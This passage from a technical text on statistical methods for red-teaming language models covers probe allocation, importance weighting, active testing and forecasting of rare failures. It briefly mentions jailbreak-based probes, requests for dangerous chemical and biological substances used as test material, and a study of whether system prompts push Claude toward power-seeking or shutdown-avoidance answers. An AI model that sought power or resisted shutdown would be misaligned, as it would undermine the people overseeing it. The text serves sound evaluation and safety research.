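After choosing its regions, a red team must decide how many new probes to send to each. Survey statisticians have worked on this question since the 1930s, and their answer doesn't require a trustworthy model of where the failures are. The team can favor some prompts over others for any reason, as long as it draws them at random and knows each prompt's chance of selection.

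Suppose a list contains N prompts. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails on prompt i and 0 if it doesn't, and let πᵢ be the probability that the team's procedure selects prompt i. The team estimates the list's failure rate by adding up yᵢ/πᵢ over the prompts it tried and dividing by N, so a failure on a prompt with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten failures. Averaged over all the samples the team might have drawn, prompt i contributes πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ to the sum, so the estimate averages out to the true failure rate. This holds for any selection probabilities, as long as none of them is zero. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952.

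Supporters value random sampling with known probabilities because the team's own random draw guarantees an unbiased estimate. A wrong guess about where failures lie makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

The red team that heard the invented assistant was weak in Swahili sent 80 of its 100 probes there. If it draws prompts at random within each region and weights each region's result by usage share, its estimate of the overall failure rate is right on average, with a standard error of 0.94 percentage points. Spreading the probes in proportion to use would have lowered the standard error to 0.58 points. The rumor was true, but sending so many probes to Swahili made the overall estimate less precise because it left only 20 for the other 99% of use.

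### Neyman allocation

The team can calculate how far to lean toward a region. Let wᵢ be region i's usage share, nᵢ its number of probes, and sᵢ the standard deviation of its results, which is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) for a failure rate of pᵢ. The variance of the estimated overall rate is

w₁²s₁²/n₁ + w₂²s₂²/n₂ + … + wₖ²sₖ²/nₖ.

One more probe of region i lowers this by

wᵢ²sᵢ²/nᵢ − wᵢ²sᵢ²/(nᵢ + 1) = wᵢ²sᵢ²/[nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)].

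The gain shrinks with every probe a region receives. A team that always sends the next probe to the region with the largest gain will therefore reach the best possible allocation for any budget. With many probes, the gains end up nearly equal, which means that wᵢsᵢ/nᵢ is about the same in every region. For a total of n probes, this gives

nᵢ = n × wᵢsᵢ/(w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ),

and the variance falls to (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)²/n. Jerzy Neyman published this allocation in 1934. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, point out that the probe-by-probe version is the Huntington–Hill rule, which divides seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. If a probe of region i costs cᵢ, the ideal number becomes proportional to wᵢsᵢ/√cᵢ, so a region where probes cost four times as much gets half as many.

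Regions A, B and C from the earlier example have usage shares of 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005. Suppose their true failure rates are 2%, 20% and 20%. Individual results then have standard deviations of 14, 40 and 40 percentage points, and wᵢsᵢ is 0.126, 0.038 and 0.002. With 1,000 probes, the allocations compare as follows.

| Allocation | A | B | C | Standard error of the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
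| Neyman | 759 | 229 | 12 | 0.52 |
| Proportional to usage share | 900 | 95 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.72 |

The team would need about 1,220 probes to match Neyman allocation's precision if it allocated them in proportion to use, or about 1,890 if it gave every region the same number. The gain over proportional allocation is modest because region A accounts for most of the use and most of the total variance. The gain is larger for the invented assistant, which fails 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the time in its three regions. Neyman allocation gives Swahili 97 of 1,000 probes, while proportional allocation gives it 10 and needs about twice as many probes in total for the same precision.

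All of these figures are for the overall rate. With twelve probes, the estimate of C's own rate has a standard error of more than 11 points. A team that needs C's rate has to set a minimum number of probes for C, as Morikawa and colleagues advise for small groups that matter.

### Learning the variances while sampling

Neyman's formula requires standard deviations that the team doesn't know before probing, which is the circularity that supporters of Bayesian design object to. The obvious remedy is a pilot, a small first round of probes in every region. The team estimates the standard deviations from the pilot and uses them in the formula, which statisticians call "plugging in".

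This can go badly wrong with rare failures. If region A fails 2% of the time, a pilot of ten probes has an 82% chance of showing no failures. If the pilot shows none, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the formula assigns A no more probes. A's estimated failure rate then stays at zero, and the overall estimate misses nearly half of the true rate of 3.8%. A larger budget doesn't help, because all the extra probes go to the other regions.

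TS-Neyman avoids this trap by treating each region's variance as uncertain. The letters "TS" stand for Thompson sampling.

1. Send a few probes to every region, at least two each.
2. For each region, draw a plausible variance at random from the posterior given the results so far.
3. Use that draw in place of sᵢ² to compute the gain wᵢ²sᵢ²/[nᵢ(nᵢ + 1)].
4. Send the next probe to the region with the largest gain, update its posterior and return to the second step.

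The posterior comes from a normal model with a prior that counts as a few extra observations. Suppose the prior is worth two observations and has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no result. After ten non-failures, the posterior for the region's variance is centered near (2 × 0.25 + 9 × 0)/(2 + 9), or 0.045, which is the variance of a region that fails almost 5% of the time. A region with no failures in its pilot can therefore still receive more probes. As other regions receive probes, the gain from probing them again shrinks, and eventually the neglected region has the largest gain.

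Yes-or-no results don't follow a normal distribution, so this model is wrong. Morikawa and colleagues use it only to allocate probes among regions, and the estimate is still the average of each region's results, weighted by the region's size. They prove that the allocation converges to Neyman's as the budget grows, if results within each region are independent and vary at least a little. In a test with twelve priors, the mean squared error was between 0.94 and 1.04 times that of the ideal allocation.

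They tested the algorithm on a simulated model with five regions, which held 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the prompts. The model failed on 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35% of the prompts in these regions, respectively. Budgets ran from 100 to 2,000 probes. They also replayed an evaluation of a text classifier on CivilComments, a public collection of online comments, using five bands of the classifier's confidence as the regions. The classifier's error rate fell from 31% in the least confident band to 2% in the most confident. The table shows the range, across budgets, of each method's mean squared error divided by that of Neyman allocation with the true variances, so 1 is ideal.

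| Method | Simulated failures | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Gradual adjustment with a minimum chance for every region | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Pilot, then a single plug-in allocation | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Greedy plug-in, updated after every probe | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |

The scores below 1 are probably simulation noise. On CivilComments, the greedy plug-in rule went from 1.8 times the ideal error with 100 labels to 33.6 times with 2,000. The ideal error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the greedy rule's error barely fell with twenty times as many labels. At the largest budget, it used 1,506 labels on the least confident band, where the ideal number was 703 and TS-Neyman used 695.

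The comparison omits proportional allocation, which gives each region probes in proportion to its size. By the variance formula, this would have scored about 1.14 at every budget in the simulation, equal to TS-Neyman's worst result, without a pilot or a posterior. The five CivilComments bands are about the same size, so equal and proportional allocation are nearly the same there, and TS-Neyman's error was 7% to 14% lower. A plug-in rule can therefore lose far more accuracy than a good adaptive rule gains. A team without the means to adapt carefully loses little accuracy by sampling in proportion to use.

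### Keeping the estimate unbiased

Adapting after every probe also weakens the guarantee of unbiasedness that attracted survey statisticians to random sampling. A region that happens to show no failures early on gets fewer further probes, so an estimate that is too low tends to stay low, while one that is too high leads to more probes, which correct it. The bias vanishes as the budget grows, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that such an estimate need not be unbiased at any finite budget.

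Their alternative uses two stages. The team first runs a pilot with the same number of probes in every region, then uses the results to decide how many new probes to send to each region, with at least one for every region. It estimates the overall failure rate separately from each stage and averages the two estimates with a weight it chose before seeing any results. The pilot estimate is unbiased because the allocation of probes doesn't depend on outcomes. The second estimate is also unbiased, even though its allocation depends on the pilot results, because it uses only new probes.

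Shen and colleagues use data from all regions to estimate the variance in regions where the pilot found no failures. They assume that failure rates across regions follow a Beta distribution, and estimate its mean and spread from the whole pilot. If most regions with no failures in four probes turn out to have low but varied rates, each gets a small positive variance instead of zero.

They tried this on 107 combinations of a benchmark and a language model, treating each question as a region and repeated answers as probes. With an average of 8 answers per question, half of them in the pilot, the estimate's variance was 12.8% lower than under equal allocation. With 64 answers, about a quarter of them in the pilot, it was 33.6% lower. Plugging in the raw pilot variances reduced it by only 5.7% to 8.5%, even after they tuned that method with hindsight. Their design also had lower error than their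 adaptation of TS-Neyman to yes-or-no results. But knowing each question's variance exactly would have reduced the estimate's variance by about 60%, so learning those variances from a small budget still loses much of the possible reduction.

### Active testing and its weights

Sampling by region is coarse because every prompt in a region has the same chance of selection. Active testing sets a separate probability for each prompt. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Active Testing* to evaluate classifiers when labeling every input in a large pool would cost too much. A surrogate model predicts how badly the tested model will do on each input, and the team draws the next input at random, with probabilities proportional to the predictions. The team can retrain the surrogate after each label.

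The weights that correct for this come from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. A team draws M of N prompts, one at a time and without repeats. Let q be the probability that its m-th prompt had of being chosen from those that remained, and let y be 1 if the model failed on it. Then

y/(Nq) + (failures already found)/N

is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for the whole list. The first term estimates what the untried prompts contribute, and the second counts what the team already knows. A plain average of these M estimates would give earlier prompts more influence than later ones. Farquhar and colleagues combine them with unequal coefficients that remove this tilt, and they call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It multiplies each result by a weight

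v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

and averages the weighted results.

If every remaining prompt has the same chance of selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket is zero and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the team tries the whole list, because N − M is then zero. Otherwise, a prompt's weight falls as its chance of selection rises. For example, on the first draw from a list of 1,000 prompts with a budget of 100, a prompt with five times the average chance has a weight of 0.28, so a failure on it adds 0.28 percentage points to the estimated rate. A prompt with a tenth of the average chance has a weight of 9.1, so a failure on it adds 9.1 points.

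The estimate is unbiased as long as every prompt has a nonzero probability of being chosen. If some prompts can never be chosen, the estimate omits their failures and is too low by exactly that amount. This rules out always picking the highest-scoring prompt, including when the score is based on expected information gain. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making some choices uniformly at random, say one in ten, or turning the scores into selection probabilities.

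Well-chosen probabilities make the estimate much more precise. If a team knew which prompts fail and drew only from those, with equal chances, a single probe would give exactly the right rate. Real surrogates are much less accurate. In tests on image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. Results depended on the surrogate. For one network trained on 250 images, using its own uncertainty to guide selection worked worse than random sampling because the network often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A random forest, a simpler kind of model that makes different mistakes, did best in the same test.

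### Why mutual information did worse than predictive entropy

Kossen and colleagues also tried mutual information, the quantity that Bayesian designers maximize. It did worse than predictive entropy, which favors inputs whose outcome is hard to predict. In the games of Twenty Questions described earlier, mutual information did better than predictive entropy.

In Twenty Questions, an unpredictable reply that doesn't depend on the hidden answer is worthless, but an evaluator who wants the average result over a list of prompts has to count unpredictable results too. Suppose the surrogate predicts that the model fails exactly half the time on one group of prompts, with no uncertainty about that rate. The results on those prompts have zero mutual information with the surrogate's parameters, yet the prompts may account for most of the failures on the list. A team that selects prompts by mutual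 information will rarely draw them and will have to give them very large weights when it does.

This result shows how much can go wrong when a team tests a model using a rule designed for training one. Kossen and colleagues didn't test information gain about the overall failure rate, so the result isn't evidence against that criterion.

### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute for large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a fixed surrogate, a language model given a few labeled examples in its prompt. They evaluated Llama 2 models from 2023 on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the median case, active testing had 32% lower squared error than random sampling, which would have needed about 47% more labels to match it. A 7-billion-parameter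 surrogate was good enough to guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

Active testing gave a poor estimate in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a similar model on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the largest losses, 75% were mislabeled. The problem disappeared after the researchers removed 136 reviews with high losses, most of them mislabeled. The likely explanation is that both models were confident of the correct answer, so the surrogate gave these reviews very little chance of selection. When one was selected, the wrong label produced a huge loss, and dividing by the low probability made it larger still. The weaker surrogate was less confident and did not cause this problem.

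Judges' errors pose the same danger to red teams. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response to a prompt that the surrogate rated as safe, the mistake can add several points to the estimated failure rate. With equal-weight random sampling, the same mistake would add only one failure to the count.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE also fails when models write free-form answers. They first measured the surrogate's uncertainty word by word, and LURE did no better than uniform sampling. This was partly because a model can phrase one answer in many ways, so uncertain wording doesn't imply an uncertain answer. LURE still did no better when they switched to semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. They concluded that the individual weights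 were at fault, because these magnify every case where the surrogate is confident and the tested model isn't.

So they returned to regions. A small surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one region, and the rest fall into four regions of equal size according to their semantic entropy. A region with N questions receives labels in proportion to

N × (√(c(1 − c)) + 0.75),

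where c is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common answer. Within each region the team draws at random. The estimate is unbiased for any allocation that gives every region at least one label, however poor the surrogate.

Because √(c(1 − c)) is at most 0.5, adding the constant 0.75 ensures that no question has more than 1.67 times another's chance of selection, apart from rounding. Even this mild preference saved an average of 22.9% of the labels across four benchmarks, with a range of 15% to 28%. In a closer study of one benchmark, the mean squared error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's, compared with 91.4% when the regions received labels in proportion to their size and 82.8% when Liu and colleagues used the true variances. At one budget, the method appeared to beat the allocation based on true variances, which suggests that differences of a few points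 are within the noise. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Liu and colleagues leave open-ended responses, the usual material of red teaming, to later work.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few expert labels

A red team can often afford to run the model on every prompt and have an automated judge label every response, but can pay experts to check only some. The automated labels may be badly biased. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, experts found a security risk in 52.5%, while the automated judge flagged about 65.5%.

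Prediction-powered inference uses the expert labels to correct the automated ones. Suppose a team draws 100 of these conversations at random, and the experts flag 50% of them while the judge flags 63%. The judge flagged 65.5% of the whole set, so the sample contains slightly too few of the conversations that the judge flags. The team adds the 2.5-point difference to the experts' 50% and gets 52.5%. The judge's bias cancels because it affects the sample and the whole set alike.

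Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this correction with LURE. In place of each expert result y, they average

v × [y − λ(g − G)],

where v is the LURE weight, g is the cheap label for the same item, G is the average cheap label over the whole list, and λ sets the strength of the correction. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased. With the best λ, the variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would otherwise be, where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. In the security example, the judge's labels have a correlation of about 0.59 with the experts'. If the team samples at random, 100 expert labels are then worth about 153. A badly chosen λ can increase the variance, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest a cautious value of one half unless the cheap labels are known to be good.

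With this correction, the team should also change which items it sends to experts, favoring those where the cheap label is likely to be wrong, even if the predicted failure rate is low. In tests on four numerical datasets and two sets of images, none involving language models, the combined method generally had lower error and narrower confidence intervals than random sampling or LURE alone. On both sets of images, random sampling did better than plain LURE because the surrogate predicted losses poorly and inflated the weights. The combined method was less affected because it applies the weights only to what the cheap labels don't explain.

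### Heavy weights when failures are rare

Random sampling needs the most samples when failures are rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million uniform samples. In the experiments of *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), direct sampling found no failures for most of the targets when it used the same number of labels as the proposed method. A team can reduce the number of samples only by favoring prompts that seem likely to fail, which makes the weights uneven.

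Suppose a surrogate flags 1% of use as suspicious. The model fails on 10% of those prompts and on 0.05% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. A team that trusts the surrogate sends 900 of its 1,000 probes to the suspicious prompts and 100 to everything else. About 95% of the time, those 100 probes find no failures, and the team reports a rate of about 0.10%. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.01 percentage points, because it again treats a region without observed failures as having no variance. The other 5% of the time, the 100 probes usually find a single failure. Because each of those probes represents nearly 1% of all use, that one failure raises the estimate to about 1.1%.

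The average of these outcomes is 0.15%, as expected, but almost every team using this plan will report a figure a third too low and appear very confident in it. The true standard error is 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for sampling in proportion to use. Neyman allocation would have sent only about 120 probes to the suspicious prompts, even though they fail 200 times as often, and reduced the standard error to 0.08. An unbiased estimate therefore needs an interval that stays valid with few failures, such as the confidence sequences of Hsu and Shekhar.

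Several methods are designed to find rare failures while keeping the sampling probabilities known. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses a small number of runs to learn a sampling distribution that concentrates on failure-prone inputs, then uses weights to correct for that concentration. It reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, work on the response instead of the prompt, letting the model write partial responses and shifting sampling toward those whose internal signals suggest a failure is coming. Both approaches depend on some early sign of trouble, so failures without one will still take many runs to measure.

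Some of the researchers behind active testing later argued for abandoning weights. In *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out that LURE weights the first probes when the surrogate has the least data, and can't revise those weights later. They instead train the surrogate to predict the result for every item and report the average prediction, as ProEval does. This can work better with very few labels, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found on some data. But when Berrada and colleagues tried it with fixed surrogates that needed little compute, it usually did much worse than LURE, because the surrogates' errors went straight into the estimate.

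### What the list of prompts represents

An unbiased estimate describes the list that the team sampled from. According to Berrada and colleagues, the estimate carries over to real use only if that list is itself a random sample of real use. A red team that samples perfectly from 5,000 prompts written by its own testers will learn only how often the model fails on its testers' prompts.

The size of the list also limits precision. If 1% of 3,000 real conversations are failures, checking all of them still leaves a standard error of 0.18 percentage points in the estimated failure rate for wider use, and no choice of probes can reduce that error.

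Weighting by usage share corrects part of the mismatch. A team whose list has too many Swahili prompts can scale them down, provided it knows how common Swahili is and its Swahili prompts resemble those that users write. It can't scale up a kind of request that is missing from the list. There is no list from which to sample determined attackers' prompts, because attackers invent new ones when the old ones stop working. A team can still measure how often known attacks succeed, but the standard error of that estimate doesn't account for attacks that nobody has written yet.

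## Whether the same probes can find failures and measure their rates

Random draws from real use can measure a failure rate but turn up few failures when failures are rare, while diversity-seeking search turns up many failures but doesn't estimate how common they are. A red team would save money if one set of probes could both find failures and measure their rates.

Finding failures can conflict with measuring their rates because a probe that is almost certain to produce a failure provides little new information, while a probe of unfamiliar prompts provides more but will often find no failure. Suppose region D contains prompts built on a known jailbreak, and 44 of 48 probes there have produced failures. With a uniform prior, the team's posterior for D's failure rate is Beta(45, 5), which has a mean of 90%. Region E contains legal questions that nobody has tried, and the team's prior for its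 failure rate is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. The next probe has a 90% chance of producing a failure in D and a 10% chance in E, but its expected information gain about the region's failure rate is only 0.010 nats in D, compared with 0.042 nats in E.

With 100 probes of D, the team can expect to find about 90 more failures and reduce the standard deviation of D's failure rate from 4.2 points to 2.4. With 100 probes of E, it can expect to find about 10 more failures and reduce the standard deviation of E's rate from 9.0 points to about 2.7. If D makes up 0.1% of use and E makes up 10%, D adds only 0.004 points of uncertainty to the overall failure rate, while E adds 0.9. Finding 90 more failures in D would therefore barely change the estimate of the overall rate.

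The two goals are compatible up to a point, though. In the earlier example, where the surrogate flags 1% of use as suspicious, the team could expect these results from 1,000 probes.

| Probes sent to suspicious prompts | Failures found | Standard error of the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (proportional to use) | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 120 (Neyman allocation) | 12 | 0.08 |
| 900 | 90 | 0.22 |

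Increasing the number of suspicious prompts from 10 to 120 finds more failures and also improves the estimate of the failure rate. Beyond 120, finding more failures makes the estimate less precise. When failures are rare, Neyman allocation assigns probes to regions of equal size roughly in proportion to the square root of their failure rates, so a region that fails 100 times as often as another gets about ten times as many probes. A team that wanted only to find failures would send all its probes to the region that fails more often.

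### ProEval's search for failures

ProEval uses one surrogate model for both goals but chooses probes differently for each. To estimate the overall rate, it uses Bayesian quadrature and picks the prompts that most reduce the variance of an average. To find failures, Huang and colleagues score each prompt x by

v(x) if μ(x) + β√v(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise,

and pick the highest score. Here μ(x) and v(x) are the surrogate's mean and variance for the prompt's failure score, and λ is the threshold for a failure. The number β controls how likely a failure must be. At β = 0, a prompt qualifies if the surrogate gives it at least a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold.

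Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0 and the surrogate predicts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three prompts, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. A search for the most likely failure would pick the first prompt, and a search for the greatest uncertainty would pick the third. ProEval picks the second because it is the more uncertain of the two probable failures.

The simplest version of the search picks questions from an existing pool. A second version gives the highest-scoring questions to a language model as examples and asks it to write a harder one. The new questions tend to copy the examples' subject matter, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. The third version therefore sorts the pool into topics and picks one separately with UCB1, a standard rule that favors options with good results but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The language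 model then has to write a question on that topic that targets the same weakness as the examples.

Huang and colleagues tested these versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini 3 Pro writing the new questions. Each run had 100 questions, and the table averages ten runs. The diversity score combines how evenly the questions are spread over topics with how far apart their embeddings are. With their scaling, the highest possible score is 0.75.

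| Source of questions | StrategyQA: failures | StrategyQA: diversity | GSM8K: failures | GSM8K: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random | 17.3% | 0.59 | 7.0% | 0.59 |
| Pool, ProEval's choice | 48.0% | 0.54 | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| New, no guidance | 30.3% | 0.64 | 7.3% | 0.69 |
| New, random topic | 20.0% | 0.71 | 5.3% | 0.73 |
| New, random examples | 22.3% | 0.74 | 6.3% | 0.75 |
| New, ProEval's examples | 40.3% | 0.71 | 27.7% | 0.73 |
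| New, ProEval's examples and topic | 26.0% | 0.74 | 31.3% | 0.73 |

The best evidence for the surrogate comes from comparing random examples with ProEval's, because the instructions to the language model were otherwise the same. ProEval's examples raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on StrategyQA and from 6.3% to 27.7% on GSM8K. The evidence for choosing topics is weaker. On StrategyQA, choosing topics raised diversity slightly but lowered the failure rate below that of questions written without guidance. A version with tuned embeddings did slightly better, at 33.0%. But on four other target models, the topic-by-topic search always beat unguided writing. For GPT-5, it produced failures on 17.2% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 5.1% for unguided writing.

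Some of these failures could be mistakes by Gemini 3 Pro, which also supplied the reference answers. Four of the researchers solved 80 of the new questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of the other eight, so those failures weren't counted. The test would have counted a correct answer as wrong on only one of the eight.

As with Bayesian red teaming, only the prompts chosen at random from the pool give an estimate of a failure rate. A team can't correct the failure rates from the other prompts by weighting, because nobody knows the probability that a language model would write a particular question, or how often users would ask it. The team could still feed the results into the surrogate, since a Bayesian update doesn't depend on why someone chose a prompt, but the estimate would then rely entirely on the surrogate's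 predictions. Huang and colleagues tested estimation and discovery separately, so their results don't show how accurate such an estimate would be.

ProEval's third version could generate open-ended prompts as easily as mathematics problems, but both tests used questions with checkable answers. In a new area of risk, the surrogate would again lack earlier results.

### Estimating a rate while searching

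*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to finding failures and measuring their rates with the same probes. The researchers, at the self-driving car company Waymo, started with a pool of 44,911 short recordings of real driving. They replayed each one 32 times in a simulator to get a score for how close the car came to a collision. They set the failure threshold so that 1% of the recordings, or about 449, counted as failures.

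1. The method simulates a random batch of recordings, with a budget equal to 20 full simulations, and fits a Gaussian process to the scores. This surrogate gives each recording x a probability p(x) of being a failure.
2. It then runs two more batches with a budget of 15 each. It picks the recordings expected to leave the smallest average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over the whole pool. This average is an upper limit on the variance of the surrogate's own estimate of the failure rate.
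3. It draws about 2,245 recordings at random, with probabilities proportional to p(x) raised to the power 2.5, and simulates them in full.
4. It estimates the failure rate from this last sample, weighting each failure by the inverse of its chance of selection.

The first three batches also include simulations that use less compute because they replay a recording five times instead of 32. "Multifidelity" refers to this mixture of reduced and full simulations.

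The large sample in the third step both finds failures and measures their rate. It concentrates on likely failures, but the estimated rate is unbiased even if the surrogate is wrong, because the selection probabilities are known. The table shows standard errors calculated from the published variances. The true failure rate was 1%.

| Method | Share of all failures found | Standard error of the rate, in points |
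|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51% | 0.09 |
| Full simulations only | 39% | 0.10 |
| Full simulations only, surrogate fitted to random recordings | 37% | 0.24 |
| Scores from simulations of earlier driving software | 5% | 0.23 |
| Random scores | 5% | 0.37 |

The large sample covered 5% of the pool but found half of the failures. Sinha and colleagues report ten times as many failures as plain Monte Carlo sampling and a variance about 15 times smaller. The comparison of failures is fair, but the comparison of variances overstates the method's advantage. Their Monte Carlo baseline gives each recording a random score and samples according to the scores, which makes the weights uneven for no benefit. An equal-chance sample of 2,245 would have a standard error of about 0.21 points, so the full method's variance is about five times smaller than ordinary random sampling would give.

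The second and third rows show that a surrogate can find failures well but measure their rate poorly. Both versions used only full simulations and found nearly the same share of failures. Yet the surrogate fitted to random recordings gave a standard error of 0.24 points, slightly worse than equal-chance sampling, probably because it gave some real failures a very low chance of selection and they received huge weights when they were selected.

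Sinha and colleagues chose the power of 2.5 by testing several values on this same pool, where they knew which recordings failed. A team testing a new system wouldn't know the failures in advance, so it couldn't tune the power this way. If the surrogate's probabilities were accurate, a power of one half would give the most precise estimate.

Only part of the method would carry over easily to prompts. Sinha and colleagues note that it needs a continuous score and doesn't suit purely yes-or-no labels. They also had to compress each recording into 12 numbers, and a prompt compressed that far may lose the details that make a model fail. The last two steps, turning scores into known selection probabilities and weighting the results, have no such requirements. A red team with a log of real conversations could apply them to scores from any surrogate, but it would find only failures on prompts already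 in the log.

### Forecasting rare failures from the highest-risk prompts

A yes-or-no label hides how close a prompt came to producing a failure, but the prompt's failure rate can show this because it is continuous. A prompt can have a rate of one in a million even if every response to it so far has been acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these rates to forecast failures that testing has not yet produced. It calls a prompt's failure rate for a particular behavior its elicitation probability.

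Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest rates, so Jones and colleagues study how the highest rate grows as the number of prompts increases. They convert each prompt's rate p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect that among the highest scores

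ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n then gives the score that about one prompt in n will exceed, −(ln n + b)/a.

The exponent of the failure rate therefore shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast exponent is then 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, a failure rate of 0.2%, and 1.78 for one in 100,000, a rate of 1.7%. So a team could test 1,000 prompts without seeing a failure and still predict that a prompt with a 1.7% failure rate will turn up in wider use.

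Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for each. They calculated the probability that Claude models would respond to each request with one specific harmful text. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

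Predictions of how many requests would exceed a given probability were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average. With 1,000 requests, predictions of the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude. Another test used multiple-choice questions to measure whether system prompts led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to favor actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On individual questions, the average error in predicting the highest probability of the bad answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The difference was smaller, 0.14 compared with 0.18, when no tested system prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need forecasts in those cases.

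The calculation takes little compute only when the tester can read the model's word probabilities and is looking for one exact text. To forecast harmful answers in general, Jones and colleagues had to sample at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests. In that test, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any request would have a failure rate above one half.

They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. The goal was to find the single most effective request, with either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the candidates. Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much per request, so choosing it meant trying far fewer. After 100 to 1,000 requests from each model, the forecast identified the better choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The forecast was more useful when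 the difference was large, and was right 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100.

Here, the prompts with the highest failure rates are both the ones a red team wants to find and the ones that determine the forecast. The team still has to draw its candidates at random from the distribution the model will face later. If it adds a few optimized attacks, the top ten scores will no longer follow the pattern of ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues warn that optimization can find behavior too rare to matter in use and can miss behavior when it searches the wrong kinds of input.

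### Prompts that look safe after five tries

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that a team can measure an average rate well and still miss half of the prompts that fail. Two small models each answered every prompt in AIRBench, a safety benchmark of 5,694 prompts, five times and then 150 times in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
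|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 tries | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 tries | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 tries | 1,554 | 290 |

More tries barely changed the unsafe-response rate because five tries at thousands of prompts already estimate the average well. The number of prompts with at least one failure kept growing because each extra try gives a rarely failing prompt another chance to fail. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had handled safely five times, 790 produced a failure in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures.

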